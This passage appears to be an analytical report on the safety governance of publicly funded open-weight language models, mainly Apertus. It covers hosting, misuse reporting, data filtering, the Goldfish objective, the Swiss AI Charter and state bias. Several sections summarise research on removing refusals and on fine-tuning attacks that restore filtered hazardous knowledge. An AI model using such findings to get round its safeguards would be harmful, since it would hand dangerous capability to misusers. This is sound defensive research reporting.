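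The freedom to retrain a model is also one of the reasons for publishing it. Xu and colleagues write that a deployer who disagrees with a principle in the Apertus charter "can see what to change, and retrain". This lets a hospital make the model discuss drug doses frankly, but it also lets a fraudster make it write scam letters. The developer cannot see how the model is used, which allows the canton of Ticino to use Apertus for confidential documents.

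### When a weak model is safe enough to publish

Defenders of open release reasonably reply that what matters is marginal risk, the harm people could do with the new model beyond what they could already do without it. Gemma and Qwen are more capable than Apertus and just as free to download, so a person who wants help with an attack, and who can remove a model's refusals, has little reason to choose Apertus.

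This answer is convincing for today's public models in English and on general tasks. It is less convincing for small languages, where public models are sometimes the best available to download. A scammer writing to elderly Romansh speakers would gain more from Apertus's command of the language than from a rival model's better knowledge of science. A closed commercial model might write equally good Romansh, but its owner could notice the scammer and close the account.

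Specialised training could also defeat the argument that a model is safe because it is weak. Falcon-H1R's skill in mathematics is harmless enough, but a laboratory that trained a small model as intensively on computer intrusion could give it new and dangerous abilities while its general scores stayed modest. A safety case based on weakness therefore has to show that the model is weak in the dangerous skills.

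A model's abilities can also change after release. Switching on the thinking mode of the 8B Apertus, in which the model reasons at length before answering, raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 51.2% to 71.4%. Outsiders can train downloaded weights to reason in this way, so a developer who tests only the released version may underestimate what the model could do after further training.

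The argument that others have already released something better also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. If Google, Alibaba and Meta stopped, the best publicly funded models would gradually become the best open models, and the argument would no longer hold. The Apertus team plans version 2.0 for 2027 and would have to repeat the comparison with the models available then.

### Who runs the models and who adds guardrails

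Many people use an openly released model through a company or public body that runs it for them. This host can filter answers, block users and switch the model off, so it has most of the control that the developer gave up by releasing the weights.

Apertus has several hosts besides Swisscom, which serves business customers. The Public AI Inference Utility, which is open to the public, was running version 1.5 on the day that version was released. It runs on donated computing power and does not guarantee availability, according to *Apertus 2509*, a page by LM Studio, which makes software for running models on one's own computer. The supercomputing centre CSCS offers a service for its own users and Swiss academics. Infomaniak, a Swiss hosting company, runs the model on its own machines as part of its assistant, Euria. AI71 has a similar role for Falcon.

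EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes how the local company Artificialy fine-tuned the 8B model for translation and the canton of Ticino installed it in its own data centre. In the company's tests, the model's score rose from 90% to 94%, above the 92% of the unmodified 70B model. The canton planned a first trial with about 100 employees and would use their comments to improve the tool. AI Sweden's first licence would arguably have ruled out part of this work, since it barred generating information for use in immigration cases and the canton's migration office is a main beneficiary.

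The developers leave guardrails to these hosts. For the first Apertus models, Hernández-Cano and colleagues advised people to deploy them only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". AI Sweden warned that GPT-SW3 was not a ready-to-use product. TII's licences make the user solely responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate. This is a reasonable division of work, because a bank and a school need different filters. But none of these terms requires a host to install a particular filter or disclose which one it uses. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from an Apertus chatbot may not know whether the cause was the model, the host's settings or the lack of a filter.

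Hosts can also change how a model behaves without meaning to. Infomaniak wrote software to process images and sound for Apertus more quickly, but the Apertus team found that grouping several files together altered the codes the model received, and fixed this by processing each file separately. Xu and colleagues also timed the 70B model at five outside providers and on their own system, where replies of the same length took between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds. They could not compare the quality of the answers, because several providers lack the interface that most of the tests require and usage limits slowed the rest. So no one has established whether the hosted versions of Apertus refuse the same requests.

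### How reports reach the developers

AI Sweden required users to give feedback under its first licence but only invited it under the second. Users can email the team or post on a public forum, but AI Sweden does not promise to answer. On the model's description page, AI Sweden also asks organisations using the model to give affected people a way to complain, such as an email address. This is sensible, because a patient or benefit claimant is unlikely to know which model an authority uses, but it depends entirely on the organisation's cooperation.

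Neither the Falcon 2 licence nor TII's December 2024 use policy includes a channel for reporting misuse. EuroLLM users can comment on the models' download pages, but the project has no permanent institution that must respond after its grants end.

The Apertus team has built the most extensive system for handling harm. It keeps a public issue repository where anyone can report a fault, and an address for people who want their personal data or copyrighted work removed. One month before releasing version 1.5, it gave the weights to 15 organisations, whose roughly 50 engineers and experts checked whether the models were ready for use. The Swiss firm OnPrem.ai found that the 70B model sometimes kept generating text after calling an outside tool and invented the tool's result. A wrong setting caused the fault, and OnPrem.ai confirmed the fix before release.

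Since September 2026, the Apertus team has also received feedback through Proton's assistant, Lumo. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users choose whether to send feedback and that Proton keeps the conversations encrypted. This protects privacy and should reveal many bad answers, but it will reveal little misuse, because people who get useful help with a crime will not report it.

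Developers have a mixed record of fixing problems after release. Users of Apertus 1.0 complained most that the model's answers deteriorated in long conversations, especially when the conversation switched languages. The team's benchmarks had not measured this. In response, the team added an automatic measure of repetition in the model's answers. It also runs about 65 checks on every candidate version before distributing it, including some for this fault.

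Factual errors proved harder to fix. Swissinfo reports that some early users found Apertus unable to answer basic questions. Xu and colleagues measured how often both generations gave false answers to short questions about real people and things. The 8B model's rate hardly changed, from 71.9% in the first release to 71.5% in version 1.5, while the 70B model's rose from 54.0% to 59.6%. The new models got better at recognising things that do not exist. The 8B model declined to answer questions about them 87.1% of the time, up from 27.0%. Version 1.5 also tends to name another company as its maker, which the first release did not do, and the team describes this problem as unsolved.

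These reports are about quality. None of the four teams is known to have published a record of harm people did with its model, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often such harm happens.

### The personal-data filter that never came

In the use policy for Apertus 1.0, the Swiss National AI Institute promised that after release it would regularly publish a file that users could apply to the model's answers to block personal details that people had asked the developers to delete. It advised users to download and apply the file every six months.

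The file was to contain hash values, which are short codes that a program computes from pieces of text. The same text always gives the same code, and it is hard to work backwards from the code to the text. A host could compute the codes for passages in an answer and block any passage whose code was in the file, so the institute would not have to publish the private details. But a different spelling of a name produces a different code, and an outsider could uncover a short item such as a phone number by computing the codes of all possible numbers.

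The Swiss AI Initiative does not seem to have released an output filter for its original 70B model, *Apertus 70B 2509*. In July 2026, ten months after the first release, the model's page still had a notice that no filter was available and that users should check back regularly. For version 1.5, the team dropped the output filter in favour of cleaner training data and new weights, which it promises at least twice a year.

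New weights are easier for a host to adopt than an extra output filter, but they may do less for the person who complained. The team built version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0, so removing a name from the additional training data does not remove what the model learned from the original 15 trillion tokens. The amount left is probably small, because the team stripped personal details from that text and trained the model in a way that discourages word-for-word recall. But an output filter would have acted at once on a detail that slipped through, while a cleaner dataset has its full effect only if the team trains a new model from scratch.

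The new schedule is still untested. Almost eleven months passed between versions 1.0 and 1.5, and the next weights are due by late January 2027. Hosts will then have to install them, and in Ticino, Artificialy would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new model before the canton could benefit from any deletion.

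## What is kept out of the models during pretraining?

The Apertus team put its main protections into the pretraining data. Since users can train away refusals, Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that refusals alone cannot keep people from dangerous information the model has already learned, so protection has to start with keeping that information out of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) supports this focus on pretraining, citing several studies which found that models acquire most of their core knowledge at that stage.

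The team's filters remove text whose owners object to AI training, some personal details, abusive language, and code under restrictive licences. They mainly protect publishers and private individuals. The team did not design any of them to stop a model from learning the dangerous information this argument is about, such as how to make a weapon.

### What the Apertus filters remove

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what they may copy. Most of the web text behind Apertus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that obeys these files only as they stand when it visits a site, so a newspaper that began blocking AI crawlers in 2023 would still have its older articles in the archive. The Apertus team applied these restrictions retroactively. It listed the million English and the million non-English websites that contributed the most text, and downloaded each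 site's robots.txt file as of January 2025, where one was available. If a site blocked all crawlers, or any of 11 AI crawlers such as those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the team deleted its text from every crawl since 2013.

This step removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. About four-fifths of the deleted English documents came from sites that block OpenAI's crawler. The team designed the rule partly with the EU AI Act in mind, but sites without a robots.txt file stay in the data, as do sites too small for the ranking. A blocked article also stays in the data if another site has republished it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of filter to a collection of educational web pages and then searched for passages of 50 consecutive words or word pieces from the New York Times. The share of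 documents containing one fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

To remove personal details, the team used a pattern search that replaced email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with neutral markers. Because the search only matches strings with a fixed format, it misses names, home addresses and private information in ordinary prose, such as a blog post about a neighbour's illness. The team did not apply this step to mathematics and code, where harmless strings often look like personal data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report what share of the text the search changed, but it was probably tiny, since the rest of each document stays in the corpus.

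The toxicity filter covers nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The team trained a small classifier for each language on labelled examples of violence, abuse, and bias about race, gender, religion or disability. It then scored the documents and deleted the highest-scoring 5% in each language, regardless of how abusive that language's web pages were overall.

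Large parts of the corpus did not go through this filter. The team had no classifier for Japanese or for Russian, which supplies more documents to the multilingual web collection than any other language. It also exempted mathematics, code and two English collections of educational pages, reasoning that their makers had already been selective. Those educational collections provided all the general English web text in the first 5 trillion and the last 3 trillion tokens of the 70B model's training.

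For code, the team used collections that contain only permissively licensed files, and it kept only task examples whose licences allow commercial use. The share removed is unknown, partly because the other groups that built these collections had already left out restrictively licensed material. Ordinary web pages rarely carry a licence, so for most of the corpus the robots.txt check is the only test of permission.

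### What respecting opt-outs costs

Following opt-outs seems to have little effect on a model's test scores. Fan and colleagues, who include the three leads of Apertus, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on data that followed the opt-outs and another on data that did not. Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8% and the non-compliant one 42.5%, a difference too small to be meaningful. They also trained a third model without the websites of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not these had opted out, and it averaged 42.6%. Other sites probably repeat most of the facts on the excluded ones.

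The losses were in narrower kinds of knowledge. The compliant model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false statements written to mislead, and the gap was clearest in medicine. The researchers took a compliant model that had seen 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that had opted out. With those pages, its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of public health and science claims.

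These models are far smaller than Apertus, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size. It may also grow as more publishers opt out. Still, a loss of about two points in medicine cannot explain much of the 28-point difference between Apertus and Google's Gemma on MMLU-Pro.

### The Goldfish objective

No filter catches every private or copyrighted passage, so the Apertus team also changed the training itself to stop the model from reciting what stays in. Ordinary pretraining lowers the average prediction loss over every token, and a model that sees the same passage often enough can do this by learning the passage word for word. The Goldfish objective, which Hans, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leaves some tokens out of the average:

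L_G = −(1/|G|) Σ Gₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is the token at position t, Gₜ is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads a dropped token when it predicts the tokens that follow, but it is not trained to predict that token at that position.

The program has to drop the same tokens every time a passage appears, because if it chose at random, a later copy would reveal the words that the first had hidden. It therefore bases the choice on the text. For each position, it multiplies together the vocabulary numbers of the h tokens leading up to it, then uses the remainder after a division to find an entry in a fixed table of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the entry is below 1/k, the program drops the token. Apertus used h = 50 and k = 50, which drops about one token in 50, or 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion.

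For example, the sentence "The ferry to Lugano leaves the old pier at seven" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. It is shorter than the real window, so this example uses h = 3 and k = 5. The program looks up a number for each run of three words. If "leaves the old" gives 0.09 and every other run gives a number above 0.2, the program leaves out the next word, "pier", because 0.09 is below 1/5, and averages the loss over the other nine words. When the sentence appears again, "leaves the old" gives the same number, so the program leaves "pier" out again.

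Suppose the model has learned the other nine words so well that it gives each a probability of 0.99. With ordinary training it would do the same for "pier", and the chance of reproducing the whole sentence would be 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. With Goldfish, the model has to predict "pier" from general patterns in English. If it gives that word a probability of 0.2, the chance falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.2, about 18%.

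The effect is stronger for longer passages. A 500-token passage has about ten dropped tokens, and a model that guesses each one correctly half the time will get all ten right less than once in a thousand attempts. A wrong guess also changes the text the model is continuing, so its output tends to drift away from the original.

Dropping 2% of the tokens did no visible harm. In the team's trial runs with the Llama architecture, an 8B model trained with Goldfish scored higher on nearly every test than an otherwise identical model trained without it.

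### What Apertus can still recite

To measure recall, the team prepared 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. It left some out of the pretraining data and inserted each of the others 1 to 128 times. After training, it gave the models the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. It scored the match with Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that both texts share in the same order, divided by the length of the original. An exact copy scores 1. Both sizes of Apertus averaged about 0.18, even on passages that had appeared 128 times in the training data, and they scored the same on passages that had never appeared in it.

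A low score can also come from broken output. When the 70B model always chose the most likely next token, it often got stuck repeating itself, and repetitive text does not match any book. The team therefore reran the test with random sampling, which produced text nearly as varied as the books. The score was 0.180 for passages the model had seen 128 times and 0.175 for unseen passages.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), by members of the same team, compared Goldfish with ordinary training. An 8B model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while models trained with Goldfish stayed below 0.4. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe a similar comparison on a dataset of 83 billion tokens. In Apertus's own training, the repeated passages were scattered among trillions of tokens, which may have weakened recall by itself. There is no 70B Apertus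 trained with the ordinary loss, so it is unclear how much Goldfish itself reduced recall.

The method failed on famous texts. The models reproduced 22 of the planted passages with a score of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with small differences. An extra line break or a stray space changes the 50-token window, so the program drops different words from each copy, and over many copies the model trains on every word. Song lyrics and news agency stories circulate the same way, so the protection is probably weakest for the copyrighted text that people copy most.

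Goldfish also does little to protect short private details. With 2% of tokens dropped, a ten-token phone number has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of keeping all ten. The team planted invented personal details in the data to study such cases, but it reports recall results only for the books.

### Can a filter keep out dangerous knowledge?

Goldfish does not remove facts, and someone who wants help with a pathogen can use the facts in any wording. The toxicity filter would not help much either, because a virology paper contains no abusive language. The preference for educational pages probably teaches the models more of these facts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, one of the educational collections behind Apertus, because models trained on the general web version learned too little medicine for their tests.

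Filtering hazardous science out of the pretraining data can keep a model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compiled a list of technical terms from papers on dangerous biology and removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the corpus. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance at completing answers to questions related to biological threats, and their general knowledge did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models remained resistant, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

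Filtering fails when the user supplies the information. The filtered models answered well once the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends filtering as one layer among several, and notes that researchers have not yet established which texts lead to which abilities.

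Filtering out toxic text has worked less well. Other groups found that models trained on less of it were sometimes easier to trick with hostile prompts than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. They doubt that it works against tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which don't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering gives the least durable protection against the kind of content that Apertus filters.

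Later experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents left the largest model about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing only the medical words and phrases inside documents left it as weak as one trained with a seven-thousandth. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, perform worse on viruses but did not affect their performance on other proteins.

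Jaggi, one of the leads of Apertus, co-wrote *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a recent EPFL paper that adds a second step to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one.

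| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering words and phrases | Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | Filtering documents plus reverse steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The reverse steps made the attack on the largest model take 20 times as much training as it did with filtering alone, and the model lost little general ability. But the attack still needed only 2 million tokens, about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. This figure can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to exam questions. In both studies the safeguard makes an attack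 harder but still possible. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The harmless biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets used in such research cost more than $200,000 to make.

There is no sign that either generation of Apertus used a filter of this kind. Computing time is a poor reason to leave one out, since the filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computation that went into training. A better reason is that a hazard filter built for English would miss the same material in other languages, and the Apertus corpus contains 1,811 languages. Filtering would also do some damage in biology, the subject closest to medicine, as every method in the table did. A filter added for version 1.5 would have come too late for most of the text, because that version continued the training of version 1.0.

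### What the other developers filter

The EuroLLM team also published its filter, EuroFilter, which scores web pages in many languages for educational value. The team used the scores to choose higher-quality pages, which should also remove a good deal of spam and abuse. But the scores don't show whether a site's owner has opted out or whether a page exposes a private person, and they favour the scientific text that a hazard filter would examine most closely.

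TII built its first Falcon models largely on RefinedWeb, its cleaned version of Common Crawl. It blocked web addresses associated with pornography, violence and gambling, and removed duplicates and poor-quality text. It did not apply later opt-outs to older pages. By April 2024, site owners' restrictions covered 5% to 7% of the tokens in RefinedWeb and two similar collections, according to Fan and colleagues. TII describes the data for its later models only in broad categories, such as web pages, code and scientific text, so outsiders cannot tell what it left out.

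AI Sweden did not publish the GPT-SW3 corpus. In its documentation, it describes removing duplicates and text that failed quality checks, for example because it was repetitive, and acknowledges that the data may include offensive material. AI Sweden had few opt-outs to respect because the first GPT-SW3 models came out in December 2022, before the rapid rise in blocking that Fan and colleagues date to mid-2023.

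Commercial developers have put more emphasis on hazards and less on disclosure. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering of pretraining data for safety, citing the open-weight Gemma and Llama models among their examples. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several developers' public statements about such filters and found no precise account of what the developers had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The Apertus team publishes its filtering code and toxicity classifiers, so anyone can see that none of its filtering steps targets weapons knowledge.

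## Whose values are the models trained to follow?

Filtering the pretraining data only limits what a model can know. Developers teach the model to turn down requests and treat disputed questions fairly during post-training, by showing it answers that somebody considers good. Of the four teams, only the Apertus team has published a document that sets out what a good answer is, but the team relied on models from Meta and Alibaba to write and grade many of the answers.

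### Learning from examples

A model learns tone, opinions and refusals, as well as facts, from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list about 4.2 million examples for the first Apertus models. More than half of these support the project's language goals, and 46,000 teach Romansh.

Two datasets with refusal or safety examples make up 1.4% of the mixture. About 10,800 examples come from CoCoNot, which covers when a model should decline, and about 47,000 from an Nvidia collection that mixes safety examples with ordinary chat. Only 226 examples, about one in 18,500, come from the Swiss AI Charter, the team's charter of values.

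The team left out example sets with restrictive licences. In a trial with the 8B model, this lowered the average score on 13 tests from 0.443 to 0.417 and halved the score on a strict version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The licence check did not exclude text by commercial models, and the mixture contains about 299,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

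### Ranking answers to ordinary questions

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers but not to tell better answers from worse ones, so the Apertus team added preference training on about 453,000 prompts. The team used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to sort most of the prompts into ordinary and controversial groups, based on whether a person's ideology would shape the answer. A problem about the roots of a quadratic equation went into the ordinary group, and a question about how the Russian conflict could end went into the controversial one. The controversial group also includes some plainly harmful requests, such as one to flood online forums with false claims about vaccines. After the team added prompts from two datasets of toxic and value-laden conversations, this group came to 72,698 prompts, or 16% of the total.

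People also find this line hard to draw. The team collected 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, and Qwen's sorting matched them 73% of the time, while the volunteers agreed with each other only 66% of the time. The instructions to Qwen give the causes of inflation as an example of a question with little ideological content, although political parties often argue about them. If Qwen puts a political question in the ordinary group, the Charter plays no part in grading the answers.

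For the ordinary prompts, two Llama models and three Qwen models generated answers, and the fine-tuned Apertus generated ten of its own. A reward model then scored the quality of every answer. The Chinese developer Skywork had built this reward model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it on 26 million comparisons between answers.

The team trained Apertus on these scores with a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). The method uses an answer's rank instead of its raw score. Let q be the share of Apertus's own ten answers that score no higher than the answer y to a prompt x. Training then minimises

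(q − β log Z − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])².

Here π₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to the answer before this stage, and π is the probability that it gives now. The constant β limits how far the model may move, and Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The expression reaches zero when

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(q/β) / Z.

Apertus's training strongly favors the best answers and pushes down even fairly good ones. The effective β averaged about 0.03 after an adjustment for answer length. At that value, the target for an answer that matches or beats all ten of Apertus's own is 33 times its old probability. The target is slightly above the old probability for an answer that matches or beats nine of the ten, and about a twenty-fourth of the old probability for one that matches or beats eight.

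For each prompt, the team used one answer that beat all ten of Apertus's own and one from around the bottom fifth or below. Most of the better answers came from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, so Apertus learned how to answer ordinary questions largely from them.

### Grading disputed answers

The same five models also answered the controversial prompts, this time playing characters. Some characters came from a library of 200,000 descriptions of imaginary people, and one followed the Charter. Qwen3-32B was given the full text of the Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one, so a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 gave a score of 7.4. Qwen then ranked the five best answers by comparing them in pairs, and Apertus trained on the results with QRPO. This approach follows Constitutional AI,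 a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022 to replace much of the human feedback in training with a model's judgments under written principles.

The team's check on its judge, Qwen, was weak. Qwen made good answers worse step by step, and the team tested whether its ratings fell in the same order. The defects included factual errors, typos, missing parts and faulty logic, but none involved political bias, unfairness or harm. The test therefore measured whether Qwen can detect poor work, and it gives little evidence about whether Qwen can recognise a partisan answer.

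Alibaba trained Qwen under Chinese rules that require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so Qwen might grade an answer about Taiwan differently from a Swiss reader applying the same Charter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report testing for this.

### What the Charter contains

Version 1.0 of the Charter, dated August 2025, is a little over two pages long and has eleven articles of three to nine clauses each. The team drew on what it regards as Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus, federalism and respect for several languages and cultures.

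Article 4, on preventing harm, requires Apertus to refuse requests that involve violence, illegal activity or other dangerous actions, "even if they sound legitimate". The article puts human safety above abstract considerations. Apertus should correct dangerous misinformation, avoid harmful stereotypes, and direct people to professional help if they may hurt themselves or others. Article 10 says Apertus should show no interests of its own, such as self-preservation or a desire for power.

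These rules are broad. Article 4 does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it does not separate general education from working instructions. A student asking how nerve agents affect the body and a person asking how to make one both raise the subject of a dangerous action, so the judge has to decide where help should stop. Like TII's use policy, the Charter leaves open whose law decides what is illegal.

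Under the more detailed neutrality rules, Apertus should avoid taking sides too soon, present information without advocacy, acknowledge several viewpoints, and distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking a partisan position. But Article 7 also contains political preferences. Apertus should favour local and decentralised solutions and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Many Swiss people would regard this as common sense, but others dispute it. For example, a preference for local decisions and gradual change would have favoured the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, which kept women from voting in cantonal affairs until the Federal Supreme Court overruled it in 1990.

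The Charter also shapes Apertus through a recommended system prompt, a set of instructions that a host places before every conversation. It includes a summary of the Charter, but a host can shorten or replace the prompt. The 8B model of version 1.5 also went through a short final stage of Charter training.

*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Liip, the Zurich agency, found version 1.5 more likely to refuse when it lacked information. This change fits the Charter's rule that Apertus should admit when it does not know, but the rest of the new training could also explain it.

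### How the team consulted the public

The team surveyed Swiss residents to check whether they agreed with the Charter. It recruited 163 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and through a research laboratory at ETH Zurich. Each person read all eleven articles in random order and rated how far AI chatbots should follow each one. They then ranked the articles by importance.

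The number of respondents is uncertain. The team counted only the roughly 88% who passed an attention check, which would leave about 143 people. But one person out of 143 is 0.7%, more than the smallest share in the results, 0.5%. The percentages in the table fit about 185 answers to each question.

| Article | Always or definitely follow | Usually or probably follow | Unsure | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
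| 1. Response quality | 75.2 | 17.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 87.1 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3 | 21.1 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6 | 24.9 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 6. Professional boundaries | 61.8 | 26.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0 | 26.5 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6 | 18.1 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
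| 9. Long-term orientation | 59.5 | 26.5 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2 | 21.1 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 3.3 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3% with the Charter, excluding people who were unsure. But their figures for its eleven articles average 96.4%, which is still very high. They conclude that the Charter captures shared Swiss values.

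The survey supports only the weaker conclusion that few people object to the articles. Hardly anyone opposes accurate answers or preventing harm in the abstract, and respondents did not have to weigh one against the other, for instance by deciding whether a chatbot should explain a dangerous drug dose to a nurse. They also had to accept or reject each article as a whole, so someone who liked Article 7's support for balanced information but disliked its preference for gradual change could not say so.

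The ranking task was more revealing because it forced respondents to choose. Knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and harm prevention and human agency also ranked high. Collective decision-making, the most recognisably Swiss article, ranked in the bottom three with long-term orientation and resolving value conflicts. Respondents cared most about principles that people in almost any country would accept.

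The survey was a weak form of public input. The team had already written the Charter, and respondents could not propose, delete or reword a principle. People who join paid online studies or visit a university laboratory are also unlikely to represent the whole country. Anthropic, a commercial developer, had already gone further in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the result. The Swiss team plans to open the Charter to other institutions and communities for revision, which would address much of this criticism.

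### Answers without a charter

The EuroLLM team describes only supervised fine-tuning for its 22B model, and mentions no preference training or document of values. According to *EuroLLM-22B*, the team took questions from public collections and had open models write new answers. These models came from the companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, except for Tülu, which came from the nonprofit Allen Institute. A Skywork reward model built on Google's Gemma picked the best answer to each question. The team then added ready-made collections, including two million science and mathematics examples from Nvidia. English makes up 60% of the 10.6 million examples.

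Choosing among several models probably reduces the influence of any one company's habits, but it does not replace them with European values, because the procedure involves no European judgment about values. EuroLLM refuses a request if the models that wrote its training examples tended to refuse similar ones. The team could fairly reply that it aimed to serve European languages and that writing millions of answers by hand was impractical.

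Training a model on other models' answers can leave traces that are hard to remove, which may be why Apertus 1.5 gives confused answers about who made it. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus also reproduces biases found in large commercial systems, but those biases could equally come from the web text that all these models were trained on.

AI Sweden fine-tuned GPT-SW3 on instructions and is not known to have used preference training. Its closest equivalent to a charter was the list of forbidden uses in the model's first licence, which bound only users and did not affect the model's answers.

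TII has disclosed little about the values behind Falcon. It fine-tuned the chat version of Falcon 40B on Baize, a set of conversations in which ChatGPT wrote both sides. For Falcon 3, TII mentions 1.2 million post-training samples and lists safety as one category, but does not explain which requests the model should refuse. It has published no counterpart to the Swiss Charter.

### Do state-funded models follow a government line?

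A government that pays for a model might want it to describe the government favorably. This bias could enter through the choice of training text, the example answers or the grading, and users would have trouble noticing what an answer left out.

The best evidence comes from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without revealing that they were studying opinions. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourably its writer probably viewed the person. They had labelled the figures by political outlook, so they could compare which outlooks each model described more favourably.

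The models from Arab countries, Jais (from the Abu Dhabi technology group G42) and Silma (from a Saudi company), stood out most. They were less favourable than other models to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and more favourable to people tagged as involved in corruption. The French and Spanish answers of Teuken, a publicly funded German model whose makers wanted it to reflect European values, were at the opposite, progressive end.

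This pattern fits the worry about state influence, but it does not show that the funder caused it. Silma had results similar to those of Jais although they have different owners, so region or language may matter more than who funded them. Models also rated the same people differently depending on the language of the question. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers reveal too little about their training.

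The study's Chinese results show that a state can influence models without funding them. Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese rated several Chinese, Russian and North Korean leaders more favourably than American models did when answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. The Chinese developers included private companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, which have to follow their government's rules regardless of who funds the training.

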